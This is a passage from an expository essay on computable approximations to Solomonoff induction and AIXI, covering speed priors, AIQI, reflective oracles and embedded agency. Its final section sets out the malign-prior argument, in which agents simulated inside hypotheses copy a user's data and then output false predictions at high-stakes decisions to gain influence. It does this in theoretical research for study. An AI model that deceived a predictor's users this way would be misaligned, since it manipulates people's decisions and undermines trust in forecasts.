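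Putnam's sequence is contrived, and an ordinary scene in front of a camera is unlikely to contradict the predictor at every step. But his argument also implies, more generally, that every predictor that runs on a computer leaves out some computable hypotheses. Putnam constructs one of these, and the others may be less contrived.

### Neth's dilemma

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that defenders of Solomonoff induction can't combine two of their standard replies to critics. They respond to the prior's dependence on the reference machine by arguing that the forecasts of different universal priors converge as data arrive, except on a set of sequences with probability zero. When critics object that nobody can compute the prior, defenders answer that computable approximations exist.

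The convergence theorem requires the two priors to give probability zero to the same events. Universal priors meet this condition because each dominates the other. Computable approximations might not meet it because, by Putnam's argument, each gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and another approximation can give that sequence positive probability.

Suppose two approximations have very small budgets. The first contains only *Coin*, so it gives every bit a probability of one half. The second splits its starting weight equally between *Coin* and a program that prints 0 forever. If the camera's lens cap is on and the stream is all 0s, then after ten bits the second approximation gives another 0 a probability of 0.9995, while the first still gives it 0.5. Their predictions will never converge on this stream, however long it runs. The second becomes nearly certain that the 0s will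 continue forever, an outcome to which the first gives probability zero.

Neth cites Nielsen and Stewart's (2018) general result that if one prior gives positive probability to something another prior rules out, then the first also gives positive probability to shared evidence driving the two towards the greatest possible disagreement. This can happen with approximations built on different reference machines, but also with two approximations of the same universal prior, so finding a natural machine would not solve the problem.

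### What a defender can say

One reply is to accept only approximations that give probability zero to the same events, which restores convergence. Neth objects that the whole group then rules out some computable sequence in advance, and that Solomonoff's theory was meant to avoid such assumptions about the world. This objection is serious for anyone who wants a prior without assumptions, but it matters less to the agent with the camera, which loses nothing if its predictor can't learn certain bizarre sequences, as long as the camera never produces them.

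Neth also considers the reply that the defender's real probabilities are the universal ones and the approximation is only a tool for estimating them. Neth doubts that any physical agent could hold an incomputable prior, since it seems able to represent and act on only a computable one. Even if one could, the reply doesn't help with the camera, because the agent's decision depends on the number the tool returns.

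Solomonoff treated the ideal as a gold standard that better approximations come closer to. Sterkenburg answers that *any* computable predictor counts as an approximation of some universal prior, because one can always build a universal machine that runs only that predictor within a given limit on computation. So the fact that a predictor approximates Solomonoff induction is not by itself a reason to use it. A defender can fix the reference machine first, and approximations then converge to the ideal as the computing budget grows without limit. But the theory still doesn't rank two approximations that exist today, because neither is reliable on every computable source, which is the property that made the ideal attractive.

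The most useful reply for a bounded agent is to give up universality. Neth notes that his dilemma raises no new difficulty for subjective Bayesians, who already regard a prior as a set of substantive assumptions. Sterkenburg similarly advises finding out what assumptions a method makes and asking whether they suit the data. The agent can then ask whether the hypotheses it mixes include a good description of this camera, instead of asking how close its predictor is to the ideal.

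### Cutting off length and running time

The most direct approximation keeps only programs up to some length and allows each a fixed number of steps per bit of output. This preserves part of the error bound, because Sterkenburg's proof of the log-loss inequality works for any mixture, including a finite one. If the intended hypothesis is within both limits, the predictor's total log loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most 1,000 bits, just as in the ideal case. A hypothesis that exceeds the step limit on any bit is removed from the mixture, and the inequality no longer applies to it.

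The difficulty is reaching 1,000 bits. The table gives the time needed to run every program of a given length for a million steps each on a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers.

| Program length | Number of programs | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | about $10^{12}$ | 1 second |
| 64 bits | about $2 \times 10^{19}$ | 7 months |
| 80 bits | about $10^{24}$ | 38,000 years |
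| 100 bits | about $10^{30}$ | 40 billion years |
| 1,000 bits | about $10^{301}$ | more than $10^{281}$ years |

Each extra bit doubles the time, so a computer a thousand times faster would allow only about ten more bits. A million steps is also a small number for a program that has to compute physics.

With a 64-bit limit, the inequality compares the predictor only with hypotheses of 64 bits or fewer. Suppose the best of these loses 0.01 bits more per camera bit than the intended hypothesis would. After a million camera bits, the shortfall is about 10,000 bits and still growing, whereas in the ideal case it could never exceed 1,000 bits.

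### AIXItl and its search for proofs

Hutter's bounded version of AIXI, called AIXI*tl*, searches through policies instead of environments. The candidates are programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per cycle. In each cycle, a candidate returns an action and an estimate of its expected reward. Before acting, AIXI*tl* checks every proof up to a chosen length and keeps the candidates that are proven never to overestimate their expected reward. It then runs all of these candidates in every cycle and takes the action with the highest estimate.

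AIXI*tl* is guaranteed to do at least as well, in expected reward under the universal prior, as any program within its limits whose claims have a short enough proof. But each cycle can take up to about $2^l \times t$ steps. With $l = 100$, $t$ at a million and the same computer as before, that is up to about 40 billion years per action. AIXI*tl* also can't use a program that makes excellent decisions if the program's claims have no proof within the length limit.

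AIXI*tl*'s proofs are about expected reward under the universal prior, which may differ greatly from the reward in the actual world. With the dogmatic prior, AIXI*tl* could find a valid proof that it should leave the camera facing the wall.

### Speed priors

A *speed prior* reduces the weight of programs that take a long time to run, instead of excluding them at a fixed limit. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one in 2002. A variant that Filan, Leike and Hutter analyse in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) divides each program's weight by $t(p,x)$, the number of steps $p$ takes to print $x$:

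$$S(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

Each doubling of a program's running time reduces its weight by as much as one extra bit of length. A program that takes a million steps is weighted as if it were about 20 bits longer.

The penalty limits how much of the sum can still be missing, a limit the universal prior lacks. Once every program has had $T$ steps, the unfinished ones can add at most $1/T$ in total, because each one's weight $2^{-|p|}$ is divided by at least $T$ and the weights sum to no more than 1. The speed prior is therefore computable, and a user can know how close the running total is to the full sum.

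A forecast depends on tiny probabilities. If the camera's record has a probability of about $2^{-1000}$ under $S$, an uncertainty of $1/T$ is negligible only when $T$ is far greater than $2^{1000}$. Filan, Leike and Hutter prove that their prior is computable in doubly exponential time, and that no algorithm computes it in polynomial time. So a speed prior is computable, but a bounded agent still can't evaluate it exactly.

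The error bound also becomes weaker. For a deterministic source, dominance now limits the extra log loss to the description length plus the logarithm of the running time. If the intended hypothesis has used $2^{60}$ steps (about $10^{18}$) by the time of the decision, the bound is 1,060 bits instead of 1,000, and it rises as the stream continues. The running-time penalty applies to every hypothesis that computes a whole world, including the intended one. A crude model that is 15 bits longer but a million times faster would start with about 32 times as much weight as the intended hypothesis.

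### Context trees and a model-free agent

The approximations that people have run use a much narrower class of hypotheses. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues published MC-AIXI-CTW, the program that learned Pacman and simple poker. Its predictor uses *context tree weighting*, which mixes hypotheses that each predict the next bit from the last few bits. A hypothesis may use more bits after some patterns than after others. The mixture includes all such hypotheses up to a maximum depth, and the time per update grows only linearly with that depth. To choose an action, the program samples possible futures from this mixture instead of computing AIXI's full expectimax.

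Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, reran MC-AIXI-CTW on three of its old test problems. They set the maximum depth to 32 bits for a biased game of rock, paper, scissors, 42 bits for a three-card form of poker, and 96 bits for finding a goal on a four-by-four grid. These depths suit small games, but 96 bits cover only 12 pixels of a greyscale camera image with 8 bits per pixel, so the predictor could not directly use anything that happened one frame earlier.

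Kim and Lee compared MC-AIXI-CTW with AIQI, an agent they introduced in February 2026. AIXI predicts observations and then plans, whereas AIQI predicts the total reward that will follow each available action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. With a small probability, at least 1 per cent in the tests, it takes a random action. Because AIQI does no planning, it chooses much faster. Over eight runs of each problem, a context-tree version of AIQI earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time. The computing budgets were small, as Kim and Lee shortened MC-AIXI-CTW's runs and, on the grid, let it sample fewer futures. They note that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation.

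Kim and Lee prove that the ideal AIQI's expected reward eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best achievable. The proof needs a *grain of truth*, meaning that the hypotheses must include the true relation between actions and later rewards. This condition is demanding because that relation depends on AIQI's future behaviour, which in turn depends on its predictions. Kim and Lee meet it by giving the hypotheses access to an idealised device called a reflective oracle. The theorem doesn't cover the context-tree version, which has no such device.

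AIQI can also draw the wrong conclusion from records of someone else's decisions. Kim and Lee construct a case in which one opening action leads to a reward of 1 if the agent follows it up correctly and 0 if it doesn't, while any other opening action gives a small, certain reward. Suppose the small reward is 0.2, and the person whose decisions were recorded followed up correctly only one time in ten. The better opening action then averages 0.1 in the records, so AIQI avoids it, although the agent could have earned 1 by following it up correctly. An agent facing a single high-stakes decision would probably have to rely on such records, because it has no earlier decisions of the same kind to learn from.

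### How a bad approximation would show itself

Some failures are easy to detect. If a predictor gives a probability of 0.99 to bits it gets right only 80 per cent of the time, it is overconfident, and a few hundred forecasts are enough to show this. An ordinary file compressor can also reveal missed patterns. Suppose the predictor has given a probability of one half to every bit of a million-bit record, for a total loss of a million bits. If the compressor shrinks that record to half a million bits, the predictor has missed a pattern. If the compressor fails to shrink it, the user learns much less, because no algorithm can certify that a record has no shorter description.

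The user can also test a forecast by giving the predictor more time. If the forecast changes a lot, the earlier answer had not settled. If it barely changes, that is weaker evidence that it has settled, because a thousandfold increase in computation raises the maximum program length in a cut-off search by only about ten bits, and the hypothesis that would change the answer may be hundreds of bits longer. Comparing two approximations can also reveal an error, since a large disagreement shows that at least one is wrong, but they may agree only because both leave out the same hypothesis.

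None of these checks reliably detects a missing hypothesis that has so far agreed with the ones the predictor kept. Suppose a 7-bit limit removes *Switch*, which takes 8 bits, from the toy case. After 1010, the forecast for a 1 is 0.94 instead of 0.85. In the earlier bet (win 1 on a 1, lose 10 on a 0), this raises the expected reward from acting from −0.65 to +0.39, so the agent acts. Over the first four bits, the limited predictor's total log loss is only 0.13 bits higher than the full one's, and the user can't measure even that difference without running the full predictor.

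## Predicting a world that contains the predictor

The mixture can lack the right hypothesis even without a limit on length or running time. The predictor runs on a computer in the same world as the camera, the agent acts on the predictor's forecasts, and the camera may film the results. A complete explanation of the bit stream then has to include the predictor itself, and even the ideal predictor, with unlimited time and memory, has no hypothesis that does.

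### Why the ideal predictor leaves itself out

A computer can approximate from below the probability that each hypothesis gives to a string, but it cannot approximate the predictor's forecasts in this way. Suppose a controller opens a valve whenever the forecast for the next bit favours a 1, and the camera films the valve. A program that modelled this scene correctly would have to compute which bit the forecast favours after any history, and by Putnam's argument no program can do that.

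*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that a world containing an AIXI agent is also not among AIXI's hypotheses, because AIXI's choices are too hard to compute. The problem is therefore not realisable, so the limit on squared error no longer applies and only the log-loss inequality still holds.

Adding the missing hypothesis by hand doesn't help. Suppose two agents try to predict each other, and the first adds the second's policy to its hypotheses. This changes the first agent's forecasts, so its best policy may also change, and the second agent may have no hypothesis for the new policy. If the second agent adds one, its own policy may change in turn. Direct simulation doesn't help either, because if each agent runs the other's program to see what it will do, neither program finishes (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025, *Limit-Computable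 Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*).

A predictor on a real computer is computable, so the ideal predictor would have a hypothesis for a world that contains that computer and its predictor. But the bounded predictor has no such hypothesis for a world that contains itself. The 64-bit cut-off search takes about $2\times10^{25}$ steps but allows each hypothesis only a million, so no hypothesis can rerun the search. At best, a hypothesis can imitate the predictor's forecasts by some shortcut. Where the shortcut fails, other explanations of the stream can gain weight, including ones in which agents choose the output.

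### Treating the agent's actions as data

AIXI is designed to be separate from its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him. The paper examines the most direct repair, *joint AIXI*, which puts actions, observations and rewards into one stream and applies the universal prior to all of it. Each hypothesis then has to predict what the agent does as well as what it sees.

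Because joint AIXI predicts its own actions, it also treats them as evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Under the first, the valve is sound and the agent opens it 90 per cent of the time. Under the second, the valve is cracked and the agent opens it 10 per cent of the time. When joint AIXI considers opening the valve, the probability of a crack falls from 50 to 10 per cent, even though opening a valve doesn't mend it. When it considers leaving the valve shut, the probability rises to 90 per cent. Ordinary AIXI avoids this because its hypotheses take actions as inputs and don't predict them, so an action alone leaves the weights unchanged. Wyeth and Hutter describe joint AIXI's reasoning as a kind of *evidential decision theory*, which rates an action by how good the news would be that one had taken it.

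Joint AIXI can also fail to learn a trivial environment, such as one where the agent chooses 0 or 1 in each cycle and receives that number as its reward. Wyeth and Hutter adapt a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane to show that, for some infinite series of actions, the joint predictor never reliably assigns a probability near 1 to the next reward matching the action. The total probability it gives to the correct rewards shrinks to zero. Under ordinary AIXI's mixture, that total can't fall below a fixed positive bound, which is 1/1,024 if the rule that reward equals action takes 10 bits to describe.

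No program generates the action sequence in this proof, so no hypothesis explains the whole stream, even though half of it is easy to predict. The predictor fails because of the missing probability, which seemed harmless for the camera. Its forecasts do converge on the copied bits if they are normalised, so the missing probability must have gone to neither bit, as if the stream were about to stop. With normalisation, joint AIXI's predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter give no rate for this convergence and leave open whether it extends to noisy environments.

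They also mention a different mixture, which turns each hypothesis into an environment before averaging, so that only past percepts, not past actions, change the weights. This mixture gives every history of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's own mixture gives it, so the copying example can't make it fail.

Other designs put more or less of the agent inside the world. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, has one mixture for its environment and a separate one for its own policy. Its guarantees require that the policy it follows is among those it considers. In an earlier model by Orseau and Ring, the agent is only bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. This model includes every problem that comes from being part of the world, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

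### Forecasts that change what they predict

Even a predictor with a perfect model of the world has a difficulty if people react to its forecasts. Suppose an agency announces a probability $p$ that a pipe will burst today. The higher the number, the more the operators reduce the pressure, so that the true probability of a burst is $0.9-0.8p$. An announcement of 0.9 makes the true probability 0.18. An announcement of 0.18 makes it about 0.76. The announcement is right only if

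$$p = 0.9-0.8p$$

which gives $p=0.5$. The agency could find this number by repeatedly replacing its draft announcement with the probability that would result. Each correction reverses the error and shrinks it by a fifth, so a draft that starts at 0.9 is within 0.01 of the answer after 17 corrections.

A universal predictor would also come to forecast close to 0.5, although the source is outside its class. Suppose every bit of a stream works like the pipe, with the predictor's own normalised forecast as the announcement. If it forecasts $0.5+d$, the true probability is $0.5-0.8d$, and its expected log loss exceeds that of a fair coin by at least $5.2d^2$ nats. *Coin* takes 4 bits in the toy case, so the log-loss inequality limits the total expected excess to about 2.8 nats. The expected number of steps on which the forecast is 0.1 or more away from 0.5 is therefore at most about 53.

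Now suppose the operators shut the pipe exactly when the announced probability is above one half, and that it bursts on every day they don't. An announcement above one half, such as 0.9, prevents the burst, and any other announcement guarantees it, so no definite announcement is right. In the earlier example, the true probability changes smoothly as the announcement rises, so the two must be equal somewhere. Here the true probability jumps from 1 to 0 without ever equalling the announcement.

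On a stream of such days, the predictor's forecasts again settle near 0.5, because otherwise its long-run loss would exceed *Coin*'s by too much. In the first case, 0.5 was the correct probability, but here a forecast of 0.5001 prevents the burst and one of 0.4999 allows it. Someone who knew the operators' rule and saw the announcement could predict every outcome correctly, yet the predictor never does so with confidence.

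More than one forecast can also be accurate when the forecast affects the outcome. If customers withdraw their money when a bank's failure looks likely, the probability of failure might be 0.9 after any announced forecast above one half and 0.1 after any other. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 would then both be accurate, so accuracy alone can't determine which to announce, even though announcing 0.9 makes the bank much more likely to fail.

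### Randomised answers

The *reflective oracle*, the idealised device on which Kim and Lee's theorem depends, removes the contradiction in the second pipe case by sometimes answering at random. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define it for programs that may flip coins and may consult the oracle. A query consists of a program $T$ and a probability $p$, and asks whether $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. For programs that always finish, the answers must satisfy

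$$P(T=1)>p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{yes}, \qquad P(T=1)<p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no}$$

If the two probabilities are exactly equal, the oracle may answer yes or no at random, with any bias.

Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Always answering yes makes the program always output 0, and always answering no makes it always output 1, so either fixed answer is false. But if the oracle answers yes with probability one half, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the rule permits a random answer in that case.

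This works for more than one contrived program. If a program consults the oracle a limited number of times, its probability of outputting 1 varies smoothly with the probabilities of the oracle's answers. Randomising therefore removes the jump that made the second pipe case insoluble, and Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some consistent set of answers exists for all queries at once. But the pipe operators must react only to the oracle's random yes or no. If they could see and react to the exact odds behind it, the jump would return.

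The same device lets agents predict each other. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Two deterministic programs can't both predict each other and respond optimally, because the loser would always do better by switching. With a reflective oracle, each player shows heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who use the oracle to maximise expected utility always play a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no player could gain by changing strategy alone. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. Where a game has several equilibria, as with the bank, the choice of oracle determines which one the agents play.

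### What an agent with an oracle can learn

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a procedure for finding an oracle, which the 2015 existence proof did not provide. A computer lists all queries and tries rough answers to the first $k$ of them. It checks these answers for consistency by running the programs for $k$ steps, then includes more queries and refines the answers. If no extension is consistent, it goes back and tries other answers. There are only finitely many options at each stage, so every answer eventually settles. The oracle is therefore limit computable, though not computable.

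If the hypotheses are all the programs that may consult a given reflective oracle, the mixture over them is also a hypothesis, as is any computable environment containing agents that use such mixtures. The problem is therefore realisable again, and the error bound applies. If the camera's world takes 1,000 bits to describe without the predictor and the agent, and 1,500 bits with them, the predictor's total log loss can exceed that of the true source by at most 1,500 bits. The bound still does not determine when the errors occur.

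Being able to represent other agents doesn't ensure good decisions. Leike and colleagues construct dogmatic priors for two Bayesian agents playing matching pennies without knowing the game. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever, the second always shows heads, and the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either could win every round by changing its play, but each expects to earn nothing ever again if it does. If the agents use Thompson sampling instead, then in any computable environment with several agents, the probability that each one's policy is within a chosen margin of the best response tends to one.

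Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, report that the 2016 paper did not formulate or prove its solution fully correctly for Bayesian agents who know which repeated game they are playing. They correct the solution and extend the oracle to more than two symbols. They also use the oracle to build a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. The original work on Self-AIXI had assumed that such an agent was possible. All their constructions are limit computable.

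### One mixture over agent and world

In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues removed the boundary between agent and environment. In their framework, a hypothesis is a *universe*, a single program that produces both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent keeps a mixture over universes and uses it to predict its own next action and its percepts. Joint AIXI does this too, but no program in its hypothesis class can reproduce its choices. The new framework enlarges the class to include universes that contain such agents.

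One way to enlarge the class is with a reflective oracle. The other is a new construction, the *reflective universal inductor*. Its oracle answers whether the mixture's probability that the next bit is 1, given a history, is greater than $p$. This definition is circular because the mixture averages over programs that may query the same oracle. The paper proves that a consistent oracle still exists for every lower semicomputable universal prior. A further theorem shows that the mixture's forecasts converge, with probability one, to the true probabilities in any universe in the class.

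The two constructions have different drawbacks. When a program never finishes, a reflective oracle may count its missing probability towards 0 or 1 arbitrarily. The reflective universal inductor leaves it out, which is closer to Solomonoff induction, but it requires all agents to share one prior and each program to fix a limit on its queries before each output bit. An agent under this limit can plan only a finite number of steps ahead and can only approximate the values of its actions. Meulemans and colleagues also leave open whether a given prior has just one reflective universal inductor. If it has several, the forecast may depend on which one the agent uses.

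The main results about behaviour show that when several such agents interact, their policies approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium* (in a version that allows for a shared history) with either construction. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with the other agents' choices. For the reflective universal inductor, the proof requires the planning horizon to grow without limit and the approximation error to shrink to zero.

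Suppose two similar agents can each cooperate or defect. They earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. An agent that expects the other to make the same choice with probability 0.9 has an expected reward of 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. If it treated the other's choice as fixed, it would defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other does. The paper proves that a universal prior always links an agent's policy to its environment to some degree, because universes that contain similar agents have shorter descriptions. Meulemans and colleagues consider this an advantage because it allows similar agents to cooperate. For the agent with the valve, the same kind of link can make an action look safe merely because the agent is inclined to take it.

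They also prove that, for any fixed planning horizon, there is a reference machine and a computable environment in which the agent never converges to the policy that is best under its own mixture, even though its hypotheses include the true universe. The proof again uses dogmatic beliefs. The result also applies to Self-AIXI and refutes a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that such failures would arise only for exotic hypothesis classes. Wyeth had independently indicated the failure of Self-AIXI in a 2025 forum post, but without a rigorous proof.

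### What a bounded agent could use

Wyeth and Hutter regard AIXI with a reflective oracle as an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly because it is limit computable. But they call the agent's unbounded computing power a serious limitation. A bounded agent has to stop approximating the oracle at some point, and the guarantees proved for the oracle don't cover the answer it has at that point.

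Some of the ideas work without an oracle. The agent can ask what the camera will show if the agent opens the valve and what it will show otherwise, treating the decision as an input in both questions. The predictor then doesn't have to forecast the decision, and the agent doesn't mistake its own inclination for evidence about the valve. If other people will see the forecast, the agent can estimate how they would respond to several possible forecasts and look for one that would come true. If there is none, as in the second pipe case, it can keep the forecast private. These methods require a reasonable model of how the world responds, and the agent may have no data on responses that have never occurred.

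One reply is that the failure may be small in practice. Wyeth and Hutter's counterexample requires an adversary to choose the actions, and they point out that a deployed joint AIXI might never produce such a series. A camera on a hillside also films little that depends on a forecast. Suppose the forecast affects one bit in a million, and a 1,050-bit hypothesis describes the scene correctly but treats those bits as coin flips. Over ten million bits, this hypothesis loses at most about 10 bits more than a full description of the world would. By the log-loss inequality, the predictor then loses at most about 1,060 bits more than the full description.

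This is a good reply about the stream as a whole, and it applies to most of what a camera records. It is weaker for the high-stakes decision, which is one of those ten bits if the agent's action affects what the camera shows next. Nobody acted on the forecasts during most of the record, so a hypothesis that ignores the effects of acting on them fits that part as well as one that predicts those effects correctly.

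## The argument that agents inside the hypotheses control the predictions

In the examples so far, a hypothesis that fits the whole record and then fails at the decisive step does so by accident, like *Switch*, whose program happens to specify when its output changes. Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that such failures might be deliberate. Some hypotheses compute whole worlds, and some of those worlds may contain agents who want to influence anyone relying on the universal prior. These agents could reproduce the camera's record until the decision, then output whatever bit suits them.

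We call a hypothesis an *agent hypothesis* if such agents choose its output. Researchers call these agents "consequentialists", meaning only that they have goals and act on them. The prior is *malign* if agent hypotheses have enough weight to change predictions that matter. We call the bounded agent with the camera the *user* to distinguish it from the agents inside the hypotheses.

Christiano (2011) raised this worry before the 2016 post, in *Hazards for formal specifications*. He considered attempts to define a person mathematically through the shortest program that reproduces the person's behaviour. Someone with far more computing power might simulate that person and so control what the definition selects.

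Agents could affect a prediction even if nobody has simulated them. The universal prior is a sum over programs, and what each program prints is a mathematical fact whether or not anyone runs it. If a program computes a world in which agents choose the output, their choice helps determine what the program prints. Anyone who approximates the sum, or reasons correctly about its value, has to take that choice into account.

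### The premises

Christiano's argument has seven steps.

1. The intended hypothesis needs many bits to locate the camera. The laws of physics may be short, but the program must also specify where the camera is, how it moves and how its sensor turns light into bits.
2. A simple lawful universe takes few bits to describe. If it runs for long enough, life with goals will probably arise somewhere in it and spread. Christiano expects Turing machines with only two to four internal states to be able to produce a rich enough physics.
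3. A rule for reading bits out of that universe can also be short. In a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow one fixed rule, it might sample a single cell at regular intervals.
4. Advanced inhabitants can discover their own physics, work out which programming languages describe it briefly, and find the simplest read-out rules. They can then control some of the places those rules sample.
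5. Some of them will want to do this, because control over the prior brings influence over decisions based on it, and the attempt may cost them little.
6. They can work out where users consult the prior for important decisions and what those users observe. They reproduce these observations in the places they control.
7. When a decision they care about arrives, they output a false prediction.

The user's predictor now has a hypothesis that has matched every bit so far and may be shorter than the intended one. Christiano thought that whenever someone used the prior for a meaningful decision, hypotheses containing agents probably made up the largest part of it, perhaps by far.

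### Why the shortest program might run through another world

The shortest program that predicts a camera in one universe may do so by computing a different universe, even though this seems wasteful. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, uses an invented programming language, "python^10", to show why. The programmer must type every letter outside quotation marks ten times in a row. The interpreter reduces each run of ten to a single letter and then runs the result as ordinary Python.

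A program that prints "Hello, world!" directly takes 67 characters, 50 of them for the word "print". But Python also has a command, `exec`, that runs quoted text as a program, and letters inside quotation marks don't have to be repeated. So a program that writes `exec` with repeated letters, followed by the ordinary program in quotation marks, takes 66 characters.

That saves only one character, but the saving grows with the length of the program. The detour always adds 44 characters, while the direct route adds nine for every letter outside quotation marks, or 9,000 for a program with 1,000 such letters. Nearly every long program in python^10 is therefore shortest when it runs through ordinary Python. If Python had a security flaw that python^10 was designed to avoid, the shortest programs would still have it.

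Xu then considers predicting what a person will type next. One program could simulate the typist and the room, another the whole Earth, and a third the entire universe from its beginning. Simulating the universe may take fewer bits than simulating the room, because the room's exact state is complicated and the prior ignores running time. A fourth program could simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours and print what the typist types. If that universe has simpler laws and its inhabitants do the work of finding the typist, the fourth program may be the shortest. It takes a detour through their world, as in the Python example, but the inhabitants have goals of their own.

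### Writing to an output that nobody can see

The inhabitants of a computed world can't see what its program prints, so they have to guess which events it records. In Xu's example, one program in the mixture simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. By moving iron, people could make this program print any message they liked.

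That program is long, so the message would have very little weight. Agents who wanted more influence would look for places that a shorter rule would sample. In a cellular automaton, these might be the cells that were live at the start. In a universe more like ours, Christiano has suggested that the agents might use physics experiments at energies that never occur naturally, or patterns written in star-sized clumps of matter. They could try many such places at once, although they would never find out whether any worked.

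A rule that starts reading at the first step would print meaningless bits long before any life existed, and these would soon fail to match the camera's record. The rule has to start later, but even an enormous delay can take few bits to specify. The agents may therefore have an immense time to study other worlds before their first bit is read, and the universal prior doesn't penalise their program for running that long.

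### The saving from aiming only at streams that matter

The agents still have to choose the user's stream from everything they could reproduce, and specifying that choice takes bits. If they picked a stream at random from all places in all universes, with simpler ones more likely, they would pick the camera's stream with probability about $2^{-1000}$, which already equals the weight of the intended hypothesis. Describing the agents' own universe would take more bits, so their hypothesis would always be longer than the intended one.

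Christiano answers that the agents would reproduce only the streams that someone feeds to a universal predictor before an important decision. This is the *anthropic update*, named after anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that an observer exists to ask the question.

Suppose there are 16 equally simple streams and only four of them precede important decisions. Choosing among all 16 takes 4 bits and choosing among the four takes 2, so the agents use 2 fewer bits for each stream that matters. They do worse on the other 12, but they don't mind because no important decision depends on those streams.

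In general, suppose that the streams that matter hold a fraction $2^{-s}$ of the total weight of all streams. Choosing only among them saves $s$ bits. Let $a$ be the number of bits needed for the agents' universe, the read-out rule and the agents' decision to make the attempt. If $K_I$ and $K_A$ are the lengths of the intended hypothesis and the agent hypothesis, then

$$K_A = a + (K_I - s), \qquad K_I - K_A = s - a$$

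The agent hypothesis is shorter whenever $s$ is greater than $a$. If $a = 260$, a saving of 270 bits makes it 10 bits shorter than the intended hypothesis, and a saving of 250 makes it 10 bits longer. (These figures are invented.) The 1,000 bits of the intended hypothesis cancel out of the comparison, but they limit how large the saving can be. The camera's own stream is one of the streams that matter, so together those streams have a weight of at least $2^{-1000}$, and $s$ can't exceed 1,000. If the user's camera took only 50 bits to describe and locate, the agents could save at most 50 bits, which is less than the 260 needed for a universe and a read-out rule.

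Solomonoff induction doesn't make this update on its own. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* explains that agents can take into account that a string is going into a Solomonoff predictor with a particular prior, but the predictor can't. The intended hypothesis specifies physics and a place, and specifying the place takes just as many bits even if nothing depends on what happens there. A program without agents could be restricted to important decisions, but it would need extra bits to define "important". The agents' program doesn't need that definition, because the agents work out which decisions they care about.

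Christiano also makes a claim about averages. Let $q$ be the distribution of all the streams that precede important decisions, weighted by importance, and suppose the agents' output follows $q$. On streams drawn from $q$, their average advantage in bits over any other predictor $\nu$ is

$$\sum_x q(x)\log_2\frac{q(x)}{\nu(x)} \ge 0$$

In the example with 16 streams, this average is 2 bits. As data arrive, the agents' weight therefore tends to rise relative to any rival that spreads its predictions differently. The average covers all the users the agents care about. A hypothesis written for one particular camera predicts that camera's stream better than $q$ does, but the bits needed to single out the camera lower the hypothesis's prior weight.

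### The saving from choosing whose machine to target

The agents can save more by considering which reference machine each user has. Suppose their universe takes 150 bits to describe on machine $U$ and only 110 on machine $U'$. Users of $U'$ then give that universe $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) times as much weight, so the agents gain much more by deceiving them and can ignore everyone else, including users who face equally important decisions.

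This helps the agents in two ways. Their own universe takes fewer bits on the machines they target, which reduces $a$. They also have fewer streams to choose from, which increases $s$. If one important stream in a million goes to a user with a suitable machine, the second effect saves about 20 bits. Xu guesses that the fraction is between one in a million and one in a billion. "Anthropic update" sometimes refers to this saving too.

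*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* quotes a passage from Christiano's post that includes both savings. In that passage, the agents choose at random among the places where someone uses the prior, weighting each place by how much it matters to them and by how much weight that user's prior gives to the agents' universe and read-out channel.

These particular agents aim at users of $U'$, but another universe may have an especially short description on $U$, and its inhabitants would have the same reason to target users of $U$. Xu therefore regards the argument as closer to an existence claim. It can hold even if most universes contain no interested agents, as long as at least one does and is simple on the user's machine compared with the other hypotheses that predict equally well. The invariance theorem doesn't rule out such a universe.

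### The odds at the decisive step

Suppose that the intended hypothesis and the agent hypothesis have both predicted every bit so far with certainty. The ratio of their weights is then still the one they started with:

$$\frac{\text{weight of the agent hypothesis}}{\text{weight of the intended hypothesis}} = 2^{K_I-K_A}$$

At the decisive step, the intended hypothesis predicts the true bit and the agents output the false one. If no other hypothesis has significant weight, the probability of the false bit depends only on the difference in length between the intended hypothesis and the one containing the agents.

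| Length of the agent hypothesis | Odds of the false bit | Probability of the false bit |
|---|---|---|
| 990 bits | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 bits | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1,010 bits | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% |
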